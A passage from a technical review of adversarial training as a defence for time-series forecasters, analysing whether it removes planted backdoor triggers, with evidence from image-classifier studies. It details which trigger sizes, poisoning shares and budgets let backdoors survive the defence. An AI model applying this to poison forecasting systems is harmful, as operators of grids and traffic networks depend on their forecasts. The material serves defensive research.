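$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\| \mathbb{E}[\chi(z) \mid x+\delta] - t_{\text{adv}} \big\|_2^2$$

under three constraints. No reading may change by more than $\eta$, at most $\kappa$ series may change, and the target series must stay as they are. The first version of the attack runs PGD on all the series and then keeps only the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest total change. The second version learns a probability distribution over perturbations and draws from it. It also selects the series at random, with an average of at most $\kappa$.

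The first defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the resulting forecasts. It comes with a guarantee. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $d$ series, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the cumulative probabilities of the smoothed forecast by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_F,$$

where $\|\delta\|_F$ is the root of the summed squares of all the changes. Probabilities can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the guarantee is only informative if the total change is below $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. For ten series this is about a third of the noise level, and for 358 traffic sensors it would be about a nineteenth. Moreover, the guarantee assumes noise of the same size everywhere, whereas the experiments scaled the noise with each reading, so it doesn't directly cover them.

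The second defence is adversarial training against a learned attacker. The developer alternates between training the attacker to produce perturbations that push sampled forecasts away from the true future and training the forecaster on those perturbations. The learned attacker is trained without the real attacker's target series or $\kappa$.

The table shows the weighted quantile loss, an error measure for probability forecasts. Lower is better.

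| Data and attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, first version, κ = 9 | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Traffic, second version, κ = 9 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.285 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, first version, κ = 9 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, second version, κ = 1 | 0.436 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
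| Electricity, second version, κ = 3 | 0.725 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| Electricity, second version, κ = 9 | 1.032 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Training against the learned attacker worked very well on the traffic data, where the loss barely rose even when the attack could alter all the other series. The electricity results are much less convincing. The first version of the attack more than tripled the loss after adversarial training. The second version, when it altered one series, harmed both defended models more than the undefended one. Both defences also improved the forecasts when there was no attack, so the original model was probably overfitted, and some of the benefit under attack may come from better training in general.

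### Training on a fixed set of altered examples

Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, used a simpler procedure. They computed FGSM and BIM perturbations of several sizes, added the altered examples to the training data and trained the model on the combined set. The min-max formula requires recomputing the perturbations as the model changes, which, by their description, they did not do.

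The first model forecast a household's daily power use, with all readings scaled to between 0 and 1. Its root mean squared error was 0.076 on clean test data. At a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised the error to 0.375 and BIM raised it to 0.458. Training on the altered examples reduced the errors under the same attacks to 0.093 and 0.107. The second model predicted how many days a hard disk had left before failure, from sensor values scaled to between 0 and 255. At a budget of 11, BIM raised the error from 0.072 to 0.361, and training on BIM examples reduced it to 0.013.

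Robustness alone seems unlikely to explain the hard disk result, because the defended model's error under attack was less than a fifth of the undefended model's error on clean data. The additional training examples probably improved the model in other ways. It is also unclear whether Krishan and colleagues computed new perturbations against the defended models. If they reused those from the original models, the test was easier to withstand than a real attack.

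They write of "poisoning" the inputs, and in their abstract they describe this as happening during training. In the experiments, however, they attacked trained models by altering the test inputs. They altered training examples only as part of the defence, and kept the correct targets. They used no trigger and no false target pattern. The same is true of the experiments on DeepVAR, so neither study tests a defence against backdoors.

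### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on forecasters has focused on attacks and on detecting them, and there are few new measurements of adversarial training. The most direct ones come from Anand and Pappas, who used a state-space forecaster called Spacetime. They trained it normally, then trained it further on perturbations that stayed below a detector's alarm threshold. The table gives the mean absolute error on three data sets, and its last column gives the difference between the error with and without an attack.

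| Data | Clean error, before → after | Error under attack, before → after | Error added by the attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

The gains are small. On the traffic data, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by about 5% but increased the error on clean data by a similar amount. On river flow, the error under attack fell only because the model had become better at forecasting in general, and the attack added more error than before. On the births data, the attack had almost no effect even without adversarial training.

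Anand and Pappas report an improvement of about 10% on electricity data, but both models they compared were adversarially trained. The model trained with the detector had an error of 0.35 per unit of attack size, against 0.39 for the model trained with a conventional limit on the input. This is weak evidence that training with the detector is better, because the attacks differed in size (634 and 397) and error may not grow in proportion to size.

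Another of their results suggests that PGD, at least with a small step size, can miss perturbations far more harmful than those it finds. They built an attack that needs no gradients or access to the model. It rescales the whole input history by a factor that should keep the forecast error below the alarm threshold. On the traffic data, this attack produced an error of 0.261, while PGD reached only 0.069 against the same kind of detector. A forecaster trained on the perturbations PGD finds would not be prepared for the more harmful ones.

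Time-series foundation models, which learn from data in many fields so that they can forecast new series with little or no further training, are also vulnerable. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) reports that small perturbations can severely degrade their forecasts or push them towards outputs an attacker chooses, and leaves adversarial training to future work. In energy forecasting, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) describes adversarial training as one of the main ways to protect a model from within, but proposes a detector that operators can add to forecasters based on language models. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), which studies the large forecasters TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM, also argues for protection beyond the forecasting model itself.

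The amount of computation the search requires may partly explain this preference. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) presents an attack on Google's GenCast that can induce false forecasts of hurricanes or heat waves. GenCast builds a forecast over many steps, so the attack samples a manageable number of them to estimate the gradient. A developer training GenCast adversarially would have to repeat such a calculation for every training example. The paper examines detection as a defence instead of adversarial training.

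### The cost in accuracy and computation

A forecaster that reacts less to its inputs also reacts less to real changes in them. Suppose traffic speeds reliably rise by 2 at every step. The trend forecaster is then always right, while the last-value forecaster is always off by 2. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the trend forecaster's worst error is $3\varepsilon$ and the last-value forecaster's is $2+\varepsilon$. Adversarial training therefore selects the trend forecaster if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and the last-value forecaster if it is above 1, which adds 2 to the clean error. A larger budget can thus make the model stop using real, useful patterns.

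Adversarial training increases error on clean data by amounts that vary widely between experiments. The clean error of Heinrich and colleagues' convolutional network rose from 5.24% to 6.22%, a relative increase of 19%, while their LSTM's rose by about 3%. In Xu and Teng's experiments, test error rose by about 14%, from 6.07% to between 6.88% and 6.95%, while the effect of blocked features generally fell by more than half. The increase in error was about 4% in the Bay Area traffic experiments. Developers can adjust the balance between clean error and sensitivity by changing the training perturbations, as Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) did in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*.

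Clean error sometimes falls instead, as it did for DeepVAR, river flow and births. Anand and Pappas attribute a similar improvement on their electricity data to reduced overfitting. That is plausible, but their adversarially trained models also received additional training. Comparing them with models given the same amount of additional training on clean data would separate the two effects.

The amount of computation adversarial training needs depends mainly on the number of search steps. Each PGD step takes about as much work as an ordinary parameter update. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 steps for every training example, which multiplies the computation for training by roughly a hundred, whereas FGSM only about doubles it. They chose a number high enough that doubling it would not make the attack more successful. A developer who can accept a weaker search could save time by using fewer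 steps.

Xu and Teng's exact search took half an hour per pass through about 32,000 examples, or 1.7 minutes when they ran it in parallel. At those rates, their 150 passes take 75 hours, or about four hours in parallel. The solver was probably unnecessary, because six features allow only 64 combinations of blocked and available features, and the small network could evaluate them all quickly.

### Perturbations outside the training set

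The min-max formula restricts the error only within the perturbation set. Adversarial training also helps a linear forecaster against larger perturbations, because smaller weights reduce the effect of a perturbation of any size. A neural network, however, can respond weakly to every change within the budget and strongly to a slightly larger one, since training never penalises the larger response. Adversarial training may therefore fail against a trigger that exceeds the budget.

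Forecasting studies provide little evidence on how quickly protection fades. Heinrich and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models only at the budget used in training, and Krishan and colleagues kept their attacks within the range of sizes used in training. Xu and Teng varied the type of perturbation. Their model trained on features replaced by zeros, the more damaging case, also did better against features replaced by averages than a model trained on averages. Training on a harsher attack can therefore protect against a milder one that isn't in the training set.

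Adversarial training can also protect poorly against small attacks. Krishan and colleagues tried a variant for the hard disk model that perturbs the gradients inside the network, with perturbation sizes between 3 and 11. Against FGSM with a budget of 3, the defended model had an error of 0.142, compared with 0.124 for the undefended one. At a budget of 11, its error was 0.140, compared with 0.298. The defended model was almost completely insensitive to the size of the attack, but it was so inaccurate that the defence was worthwhile only against larger attacks.

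## When adversarial training can weaken a trigger

Adversarial training makes forecasts less sensitive to changes in the input, and a trigger is a change in the input. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason people believe the method also protects against backdoors. The paper studies image classifiers, but the reasoning applies equally to forecasters. It rests on several premises, and poisoned training data can undermine one of them even when the others hold.

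### The stability argument

Let $x$ be the history in an ordinary window and $\tilde{x}$ the same history with a trigger written into it. Suppose that no change in the perturbation set moves the forecast by more than $\eta$:

$$\|f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)\| \le \eta \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon),$$

where the bars stand for the mean absolute distance. If $\tilde{x}$ lies in that set, the triggered forecast also stays within $\eta$ of the ordinary one. With $q$ for the false forecast the attacker wants, the triangle inequality then gives

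$$\|f_\theta(\tilde{x}) - q\| \;\ge\; \|f_\theta(x) - q\| - \eta.$$

The left side is the triggered error. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the clean traffic forecasters missed the target pattern by 35.62. Suppose a defended forecaster missed it by the same amount without a trigger, and no permitted change moved its forecasts by more than 5. Its triggered error would then be at least 30.62, compared with 17.52 for the undefended backdoored forecasters.

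The defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger, the target pattern or the attacked channels, and the search doesn't have to find the trigger during training. If the most harmful permitted change does little damage, any trigger that is also a permitted change does no more, even if nobody has anticipated it.

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case error rather than $\eta$ itself, but the two are related. If the forecast stays within $e$ of the true future under every permitted change, any two of those forecasts differ by at most $2e$.

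### Where the premises can fail

The inequality covers only triggers inside the perturbation set. For a larger trigger it allows any forecast at all, including the attacker's.

Even for a small trigger, the bound requires the true worst case. PGD can miss this by a wide margin, as the rescaling attack of Anand and Pappas suggests, and a backdoor could widen the gap. Suppose a model's forecast doesn't respond to a fluctuation until it reaches a certain size, then switches to the target pattern. Around an ordinary input, the forecast has no slope in the trigger's direction, so the gradient doesn't direct the search toward the trigger. A random starting point is unlikely to help, because BackTime's trigger sets about 430 traffic readings to particular values at once.

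A model that is stable on its training windows may also be unstable on new ones. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, note that adversarially trained models still make large errors on new perturbed inputs, often much larger than their errors in training. This is awkward for forecasters because the attacker triggers the backdoor months after the training data ends, when the level and rhythm of the series may have changed.

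### The attacker's targets are training data too

A more basic objection concerns defenders who train on poisoned records. In a poisoned window the history is $\tilde{x}$ and the recorded future contains $q$, so adversarial training minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta) - q\|.$$

On poisoned windows, the search now looks for changes that move the forecast away from the attacker's target. Those changes would disable the backdoor, but the next update trains the forecaster to produce the target despite them, just as it trains the forecaster to predict the true values on perturbed clean windows. The backdoor could then work even when sensor noise distorts the trigger. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study by Weng and colleagues, which found that adversarial training strengthened backdoors in image classifiers.

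Which effect is stronger depends on how often the trigger occurs, how large it is and how large a perturbation the budget allows. A forecaster with two inputs is simple enough that we can calculate this exactly.

### A forecaster with two inputs

One input, $x$, is the last reading, which follows a standard normal distribution. The other, $z$, is 0 in clean windows and $A$ in triggered ones. The true future always equals $x$. In a share $p$ of the training windows, the attacker has set $z$ to $A$ and replaced the future with $x + P$, so the target is an offset from the current level, like BackTime's. The forecast is

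$$\hat{y} = w_1 x + w_2 z,$$

and the trigger moves it by $w_2A$. A fully working backdoor has a trigger response of $P$.

Each input may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst-case formula for linear forecasters, which Ribeiro and colleagues prove for squared errors, gives for one window

$$\big(|\text{residual}| + \varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)\big)^2,$$

where the residual is the error before any perturbation. Adversarial training minimises the average of this over all windows.

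The best value of $w_1$ is 1. Reducing it by a small amount $a$ would lower the penalty by $\varepsilon a$ but add $a|x|$ to the error on every clean window. Since $|x|$ averages about 0.80, the reduction doesn't pay at the budgets considered here. With $w_1 = 1$, clean windows have no residual, poisoned windows have a residual of $P - w_2A$, and the average worst-case loss is

$$(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2(1+w_2)^2 \;+\; p\,\big(P - w_2A + \varepsilon(1+w_2)\big)^2.$$

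Setting the derivative with respect to $w_2$ to zero gives

$$(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2(1+w_2) \;=\; p\,(A-\varepsilon)\big(P+\varepsilon - w_2(A-\varepsilon)\big).$$

On the left is the cost of a little more trigger weight in clean windows, where it only gives an attacker another input to exploit. On the right is the gain in poisoned windows, where it brings the forecast closer to the recorded future. Solving for the weight gives

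$$w_2 = \frac{p(A-\varepsilon)(P+\varepsilon) - (1-p)\varepsilon^2}{(1-p)\varepsilon^2 + p(A-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

If the result is negative, the best weight is 0, because a negative weight adds to the penalty and moves the forecast the wrong way. If the result exceeds $P/A$, the best weight is $P/A$, because a larger weight would overshoot the target. The table gives the outcome for a target offset of $P = 1$.

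| Poisoned share $p$ | Trigger size $A$ | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Weight $w_2$ | Trigger response $w_2A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0 (no defence) | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the trigger is five times as large as the budget, so the stability argument does not apply, but adversarial training still removes the trigger. A linear forecaster that responds to a change of 1 must also respond proportionally to a change of 0.2, and adversarial training penalises that smaller response on the 97% of windows that are clean.

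A trigger of size 5 needs only a fifth of the weight to produce the same false forecast, so the penalty on it is small and the backdoor survives almost intact. The backdoor also survives in full if the attacker poisons 30% of the windows, because the gain on those windows then outweighs the penalty on the rest. When $A$ and $P$ are both 1, the trigger keeps its whole effect as long as $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $p$, and loses all of it once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\sqrt{p}$. These limits are 0.03 and 0.17 at a poisoned share of 3%, and 0.30 and 0.55 at 30%.

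The response also depends on the target. With the settings of the third row but a target offset of 3, the response is 0.66 instead of 0, because ignoring the poisoned windows now increases the loss much more. This may favour attackers who poison windows whose real future is very different from the target pattern. Xiang and colleagues choose 70% of their poisoned windows this way, arguing that the conflict between the history and the new target teaches the model to let the trigger override everything else.

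Spreading the trigger over more readings makes no difference here as long as each reading changes by $A$, because the response equals $A$ times the total weight on those readings and the penalty depends on the same total.

If a defender instead receives a finished model and has clean data, $p$ is 0 and nothing in training favours a nonzero trigger weight. Ordinary further training leaves the backdoor unchanged in this example, because $z$ is always 0 in clean windows and the loss therefore doesn't depend on $w_2$. Adversarial training does reduce $w_2$, though slowly if the budget is small. Starting from $w_2 = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent needs about 870 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and about 87,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

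### How the penalty treats weak and strong inputs

Multiplying out the worst-case loss shows what kind of penalty it is. With $r$ for the residual and $W$ for the sum of the absolute weights, it equals

$$r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|W + \varepsilon^2W^2.$$

Ribeiro and colleagues compare adversarial training with the Lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of $W$ to the squared error and sets the weights of weak inputs to exactly zero. They fitted both to records of 442 diabetes patients, each with ten variables. As they strengthened the penalties, the weights from the two methods followed almost indistinguishable paths. This similarity explains why the trigger weight in the example drops to exactly zero instead of just shrinking.

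A large enough budget reduces every weight to zero, including the useful ones, and Ribeiro and colleagues derive the budget at which this happens. With only the clean windows of the example, the weight on the last reading starts to fall at a budget of about 0.80 and reaches zero at about 1.25, where the forecaster always predicts 0. A developer therefore can't simply raise the budget until large triggers disappear.

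Ribeiro and colleagues also prove a result that supports the objection about poisoned targets. A linear model with more weights than training examples can usually fit every example exactly. They prove that when the budget is below a threshold computed from the data, adversarial training still fits every example exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. If some of the examples are poisoned, the model reproduces the attacker's targets exactly, as it would without the defence.

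A linear forecaster for the 358-sensor data would have more training windows (about 15,700) than weights for each output (4,296), so it would not be in this position. Neural forecasters can have far more parameters than training windows, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Noise, thresholds and changing triggers

Real futures are noisy, and in the two-input example noise helps the defender. If the true future is $x$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a budget of 0.1 completely removes the response to the trigger of size 1. Without noise, the same budget left a response of 0.59. Noise helps because the middle term of the penalty grows with the size of the ordinary errors, which increases the penalty on every weight. The useful weight also falls, but only from 1 to about 0.96.

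Nonlinearity also helps the attacker, probably by more. Suppose a forecaster predicts $x$ when $z$ is below $A/2$ and $x + P$ when it is above. If $\varepsilon$ is less than $A/2$, no permitted change can move a window across the threshold. The trigger then adds nothing to the worst-case loss on clean windows, and the forecaster still predicts the shift $P$ in the recorded futures of poisoned windows. For $A = 1$, $P = 1$, $p = 0.03$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the average worst-case loss is 0.04 with this backdoor and 0.082 for a forecaster that ignores $z$. Adversarial training therefore favours the backdoored forecaster, at the same budget that erased the trigger from the linear one.

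When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $A/2$, perturbations can turn a clean window and a poisoned one into the same input, and the clean windows, which are far more numerous, determine the forecast for that input. However, the perturbation set of a clean window contains the trigger itself only when $\varepsilon$ is at least $A$. For $\varepsilon$ between $A/2$ and $A$, the worst-case loss hardly restricts the forecaster's output on the exact trigger.

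A trained network's response probably falls between the straight line and the sharp threshold. Networks can learn steep responses, but gradient training on a few poisoned windows does not necessarily produce a perfect step. The linear example therefore gives an optimistic estimate of how well the defence works against triggers outside the budget.

The example also gives the trigger its own input, which is always 0 in clean windows. Real triggers overwrite readings that vary all the time and carry useful information. A linear response to a trigger in those readings would also disturb ordinary forecasts, so even normal training would limit that response to some extent.

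BackTime's trigger also changes with the readings before it, which a single fixed weight can't capture. The poisoned share has no obvious value either, because each insertion in the record affects many overlapping windows.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse a nonlinear forecaster that comes closer to some of these conditions. It predicts a weighted average of all the futures in the training data, and a window's weight falls quickly with its distance from the current input. The similarity of two histories $u$ and $v$ is $\exp(-\gamma\|u-v\|_2^2)$, so a larger $\gamma$ means that only close windows count. For a triggered input with target $q$, they prove that

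$$\|\hat{y} - q\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{N_b\,M\,\kappa}{N_p\,e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}} + L\,\sigma.$$

$N_p$ is the number of poisoned windows and $N_b$ is the number of unpoisoned windows. $M$ is the largest difference between the target and the future in any unpoisoned window, and $\kappa$ is the greatest similarity between the triggered input and any unpoisoned history. $\sigma$ is the typical distance from the triggered input to the poisoned histories, and $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the target changes with the input.

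The bound is small, and the backdoor is reliable, when poisoned windows are numerous, similar to each other and unlike the clean windows. If 3% of windows are poisoned, there are about 32 clean windows for each poisoned one. With $M = 40$, $\sigma = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the triggered forecast then misses the target by at most 1.3. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.1 raises the bound to 129, which is too large to be useful.

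This agrees with the two-input example, in which large and frequent triggers are the hardest to remove. Perturbing the training windows would spread out the poisoned histories and could bring clean ones closer to the trigger, and both effects would loosen the bound. However, a loose bound doesn't prove that a backdoor fails, and Nguyen and colleagues did not analyse adversarial training. They use the result to motivate a different defence, which looks for suspiciously similar windows.

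### Budgets and published triggers

The attack mostly determines whether a real trigger fits inside a realistic budget. In the two-input example with BackTime's limits (0.2 standard deviations for the trigger and 0.4 for the target) and 3% of the data poisoned, the trigger starts to weaken at a budget of 0.006 standard deviations and has no effect at about 0.046. The threshold forecaster keeps the backdoor up to a budget of 0.1.

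Heinrich and colleagues trained their wind power models with a budget of 0.15 standard deviations, which is above both figures. A budget of that size looks promising against a trigger like BackTime's, but it is still smaller than the trigger's own limit, and the actual change to a reading can exceed that limit when traffic is rising or falling.

A limit on how many channels can change may also exclude a trigger. BackTime's trigger covers 30% of the sensors, so training against changes to 10% of them, the share changed in the Bay Area attack, would leave it outside the perturbation set no matter how much each reading could change.

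Some attacks have no firm limit on size. Two of the simpler triggers that Lin and colleagues tested may exceed the limit of 0.2. One copies real readings, and the other comes from a model that works backwards from the target pattern.

BadTime allows larger changes, and by default Xiang and colleagues replace the original readings entirely with the trigger. They also include a setting that blends the two, and a low value would shrink the change enough to fit a modest budget. Their penalty on sudden jumps applies only to steps of more than 0.8, so a trigger could climb by 0.8 at each of its 14 steps without penalty, as long as it stayed within the channel's past range.

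Suppose such a trigger shifts a reading by 2 standard deviations, the target offset is 1 and the attacker poisons 10% of the windows, which is BadTime's default share. Even the linear forecaster then keeps the whole backdoor at a budget of 0.15. Removing the backdoor takes a budget of 0.5 for the linear forecaster and 1 for the threshold forecaster. Budgets this large would substantially raise the error on clean data, given that 0.15 already raised it by 19% for Heinrich and colleagues' convolutional network. The large spacecraft triggers present the same difficulty.

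There is no agreed perturbation limit for defending forecasters against backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues adapted a pruning defence called IMS, which, like adversarial training, searches for bounded perturbations, and tried limits of 0.02, 0.2 and 1.0. If these limits apply to each standardised reading, the smallest is a tenth of BackTime's limit and the largest is five times BackTime's. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has little basis for choosing among them, and in the two-input example a difference that large determines whether the backdoor survives.

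### Triggers and genuine warning signs

Adversarial training suppresses a small, rare pattern whether or not an attacker planted it, and this is hard to avoid. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

Their evidence comes from image classifiers. In one experiment they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered dataset tended to label a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. Every altered example was a plausible picture with a correct label, so it's unclear what a detector should flag. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier,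 trained on unaltered data, label it "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently, and others that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. Adversarial training is closest to the second group, because its perturbation set is an assumption about what triggers look like. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's output most. Adversarial training relies on nearly the opposite assumption, since it works best against weak triggers.

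Another family of defences assumes that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many features that matter for accuracy are rare. In forecasting, a rare feature may be the one operators care about most. For example, a brief fluctuation in an electrical transformer's readings might precede a failure, or a small pressure drop might precede a burst pipe.

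The mathematics of the two-input example is the same for such a warning. Let $z = A$ mark the flutter, and let $x + P$ be what actually happens next. With a 3% share, a size of 1 and a budget of 0.2, adversarial training sets the weight on the warning to zero, as it did with the trigger.

The loss may barely change the average error. If a traffic warning occurs in one window in a thousand, and ignoring it adds 100 vehicles to the error of those forecasts, the overall MAE rises by 0.1. On the 358-sensor data, where clean forecasters have an MAE of about 17, that change would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. A developer who depends on such warnings would have to test the forecaster on them separately.

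Nguyen and colleagues point out that poisoned and clean windows can be hard to tell apart when an attacker chooses a trigger and target pattern that resemble common movements in the data. They conclude that a defence should be judged by its effect on the forecasts, not by whether it can separate the two kinds of window.

Unlike the hat pictures, forecasting data can help a defender distinguish a genuine warning from a trigger. A false forecast target contradicts what actually happened, so in records the attacker could not edit, the predicted outcome will keep following a genuine warning but generally will not follow a trigger paired with a false future. To check this, the defender needs trusted data in which the pattern occurs often enough, which may not be available for a warning that appears only a few times a year.

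## What adversarial training did to backdoors in image classifiers

The most direct tests of adversarial training against backdoors come from image classifiers. The outcome depends on the trigger, the budget and the kind of perturbation. Early studies varied only some of these, so their results at first seemed to contradict each other. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8.

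In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training images of any class and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Clean-label poisoning is therefore harder to notice, but it is also weaker, because the ordinary content of those images already predicts the label.

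### Stronger backdoors after adversarial training

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) reported the opposite of what the stability argument predicts. Weng, Lee and Wu trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one normally and one on PGD perturbations. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and by up to 0.3 on MNIST.

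The attack was clean-label, and its trigger was a sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on the small images and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples. On ImageNet this must mean 5% of the target class, since each of the thousand classes makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

| Data | Accuracy, normal → adversarial training | Attack success rate, normal → adversarial training |
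|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% → 98.8% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% → 79.3% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Adversarial training also let the attacker succeed with a smaller trigger and fewer poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel sticker succeeded 31.1% of the time after normal training and 69.8% after adversarial training. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples, rather than 5%, adversarial training raised the success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. A different defence, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, also raised the success rate on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

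To explain this, Weng and colleagues compared maps showing which pixels each network's prediction was most sensitive to. The adversarially trained network relied more on clear, large-scale features, which small perturbations can't erase, and less on faint patterns that predict the class but are easily disrupted. A sticker is a clear feature that appears only with the target class, so adversarial training makes the network rely on it more.

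The evidence for this explanation is thin. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020) also tested a trigger that removed the blue channel from a small region. The paper describes this trigger as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training still raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. One NeurIPS reviewer noted that the paper's explanations were only qualitative. The meta-review suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that agree with the class more readily.

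The narrower claim fits the experiments better, because the main tests of adversarial training all used correct labels and so did not cover dirty-label attacks. Dirty-label attacks are closer to the published attacks on forecasters, in which the attacker overwrites the real future values.

Weng and colleagues also found that two methods for detecting poisoned images worked much worse alongside adversarial training. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, 81.6% of the images that one method removed were actually poisoned without adversarial training, compared with 50.1% with it. The attack also changed from dirty-label to clean-label between the two conditions, so adversarial training may not explain the whole drop.

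### Larger budgets and distorted images

In 2021, Geiping and colleagues trained classifiers against simulated poisons in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. Gao and colleagues call the performance of that approach unsatisfactory. In their own study, they examined whether earlier failures came from too narrow a choice of perturbations and budgets.

They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Two use small patches: BadNets pastes a 3 by 3 checkerboard onto the image, and the label-consistent attack puts a pattern in all four corners and also perturbs the poisoned images to make their real content harder to learn from. The other two change the whole image. The blended attack mixes in a faint picture of Hello Kitty, and WaNet bends the image slightly. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the training images in the patch attacks and 5% in the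 whole-image attacks. BadNets was clean-label, as in the experiments of Weng and colleagues.

With a limit on each pixel's change, the BadNets results on CIFAR-10 agreed with the earlier study at smaller budgets. The attack's success rate increased with the budget and reached 100% at 12/255, where accuracy had fallen to about 80%. But at 16/255 the success rate was close to 0. A large enough budget can therefore stop the patch from working, but accuracy was then only about 70%, compared with about 95% without a defence.

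Gao and colleagues also trained on spatial distortions, which move pixels instead of changing their values. They used gradients to find the small pixel displacements that increased the loss most, with a budget limiting the overall size of the displacements. With a budget of 0.025, spatial training reduced the success rate of BadNets to 3.03%, at an accuracy of 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving the pixels breaks up the checkerboard, so the network has no reliable pattern to learn.

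Spatial training also worked against the label-consistent attack but failed against the blended one, even with a budget four times as large. Training with a per-pixel budget of only 4/255 reduced the blended attack's success rate to 4.56%, with accuracy at 87.17%. Training with any of the perturbations easily removed WaNet.

The linear two-input example suggests why a per-pixel limit works so much better against the blended trigger than against the checkerboard. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues give the opacity of the Hello Kitty picture as 10%. Blending then changes a mid-grey pixel by at most about 13/255, roughly three times the 4/255 budget that removed the backdoor. A checkerboard turns the same pixel black or white, a change of about 128/255, which is 32 times that budget and eight times a budget of 16/255. In the linear example, adversarial training removed a trigger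 five times as large as the budget but left one 25 times as large almost intact, because a large trigger needs very little weight. The stability argument covers neither the blended trigger nor the checkerboard, since both can exceed the budget.

The journal version also varied the strength of the attacks. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 almost removed blended triggers with an opacity of up to 15% and weakened one with 20%. Dirty-label patches were harder to remove than clean-label ones. The spatial budget had to rise to 0.075 to defend against most of them, and this still wasn't enough when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images.

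Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly manipulate so much data in practice. Their argument is less reassuring for forecasting, where BadTime poisons 10% of the windows by default and BackTime can falsify up to about a tenth of all training readings.

### Random noise as a cheaper substitute

Random perturbations need no gradient search, so they would avoid most of adversarial training's extra computation if they worked as well. Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, using random distortions against the patch trigger and random noise against the blended trigger.

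| Trigger | Training data | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | No perturbation | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | Adversarial distortion, budget 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Random distortion, strength 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Patch | Random distortion, strength 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Blended | No perturbation | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | Adversarial noise, budget 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
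| Blended | Random noise, strength 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
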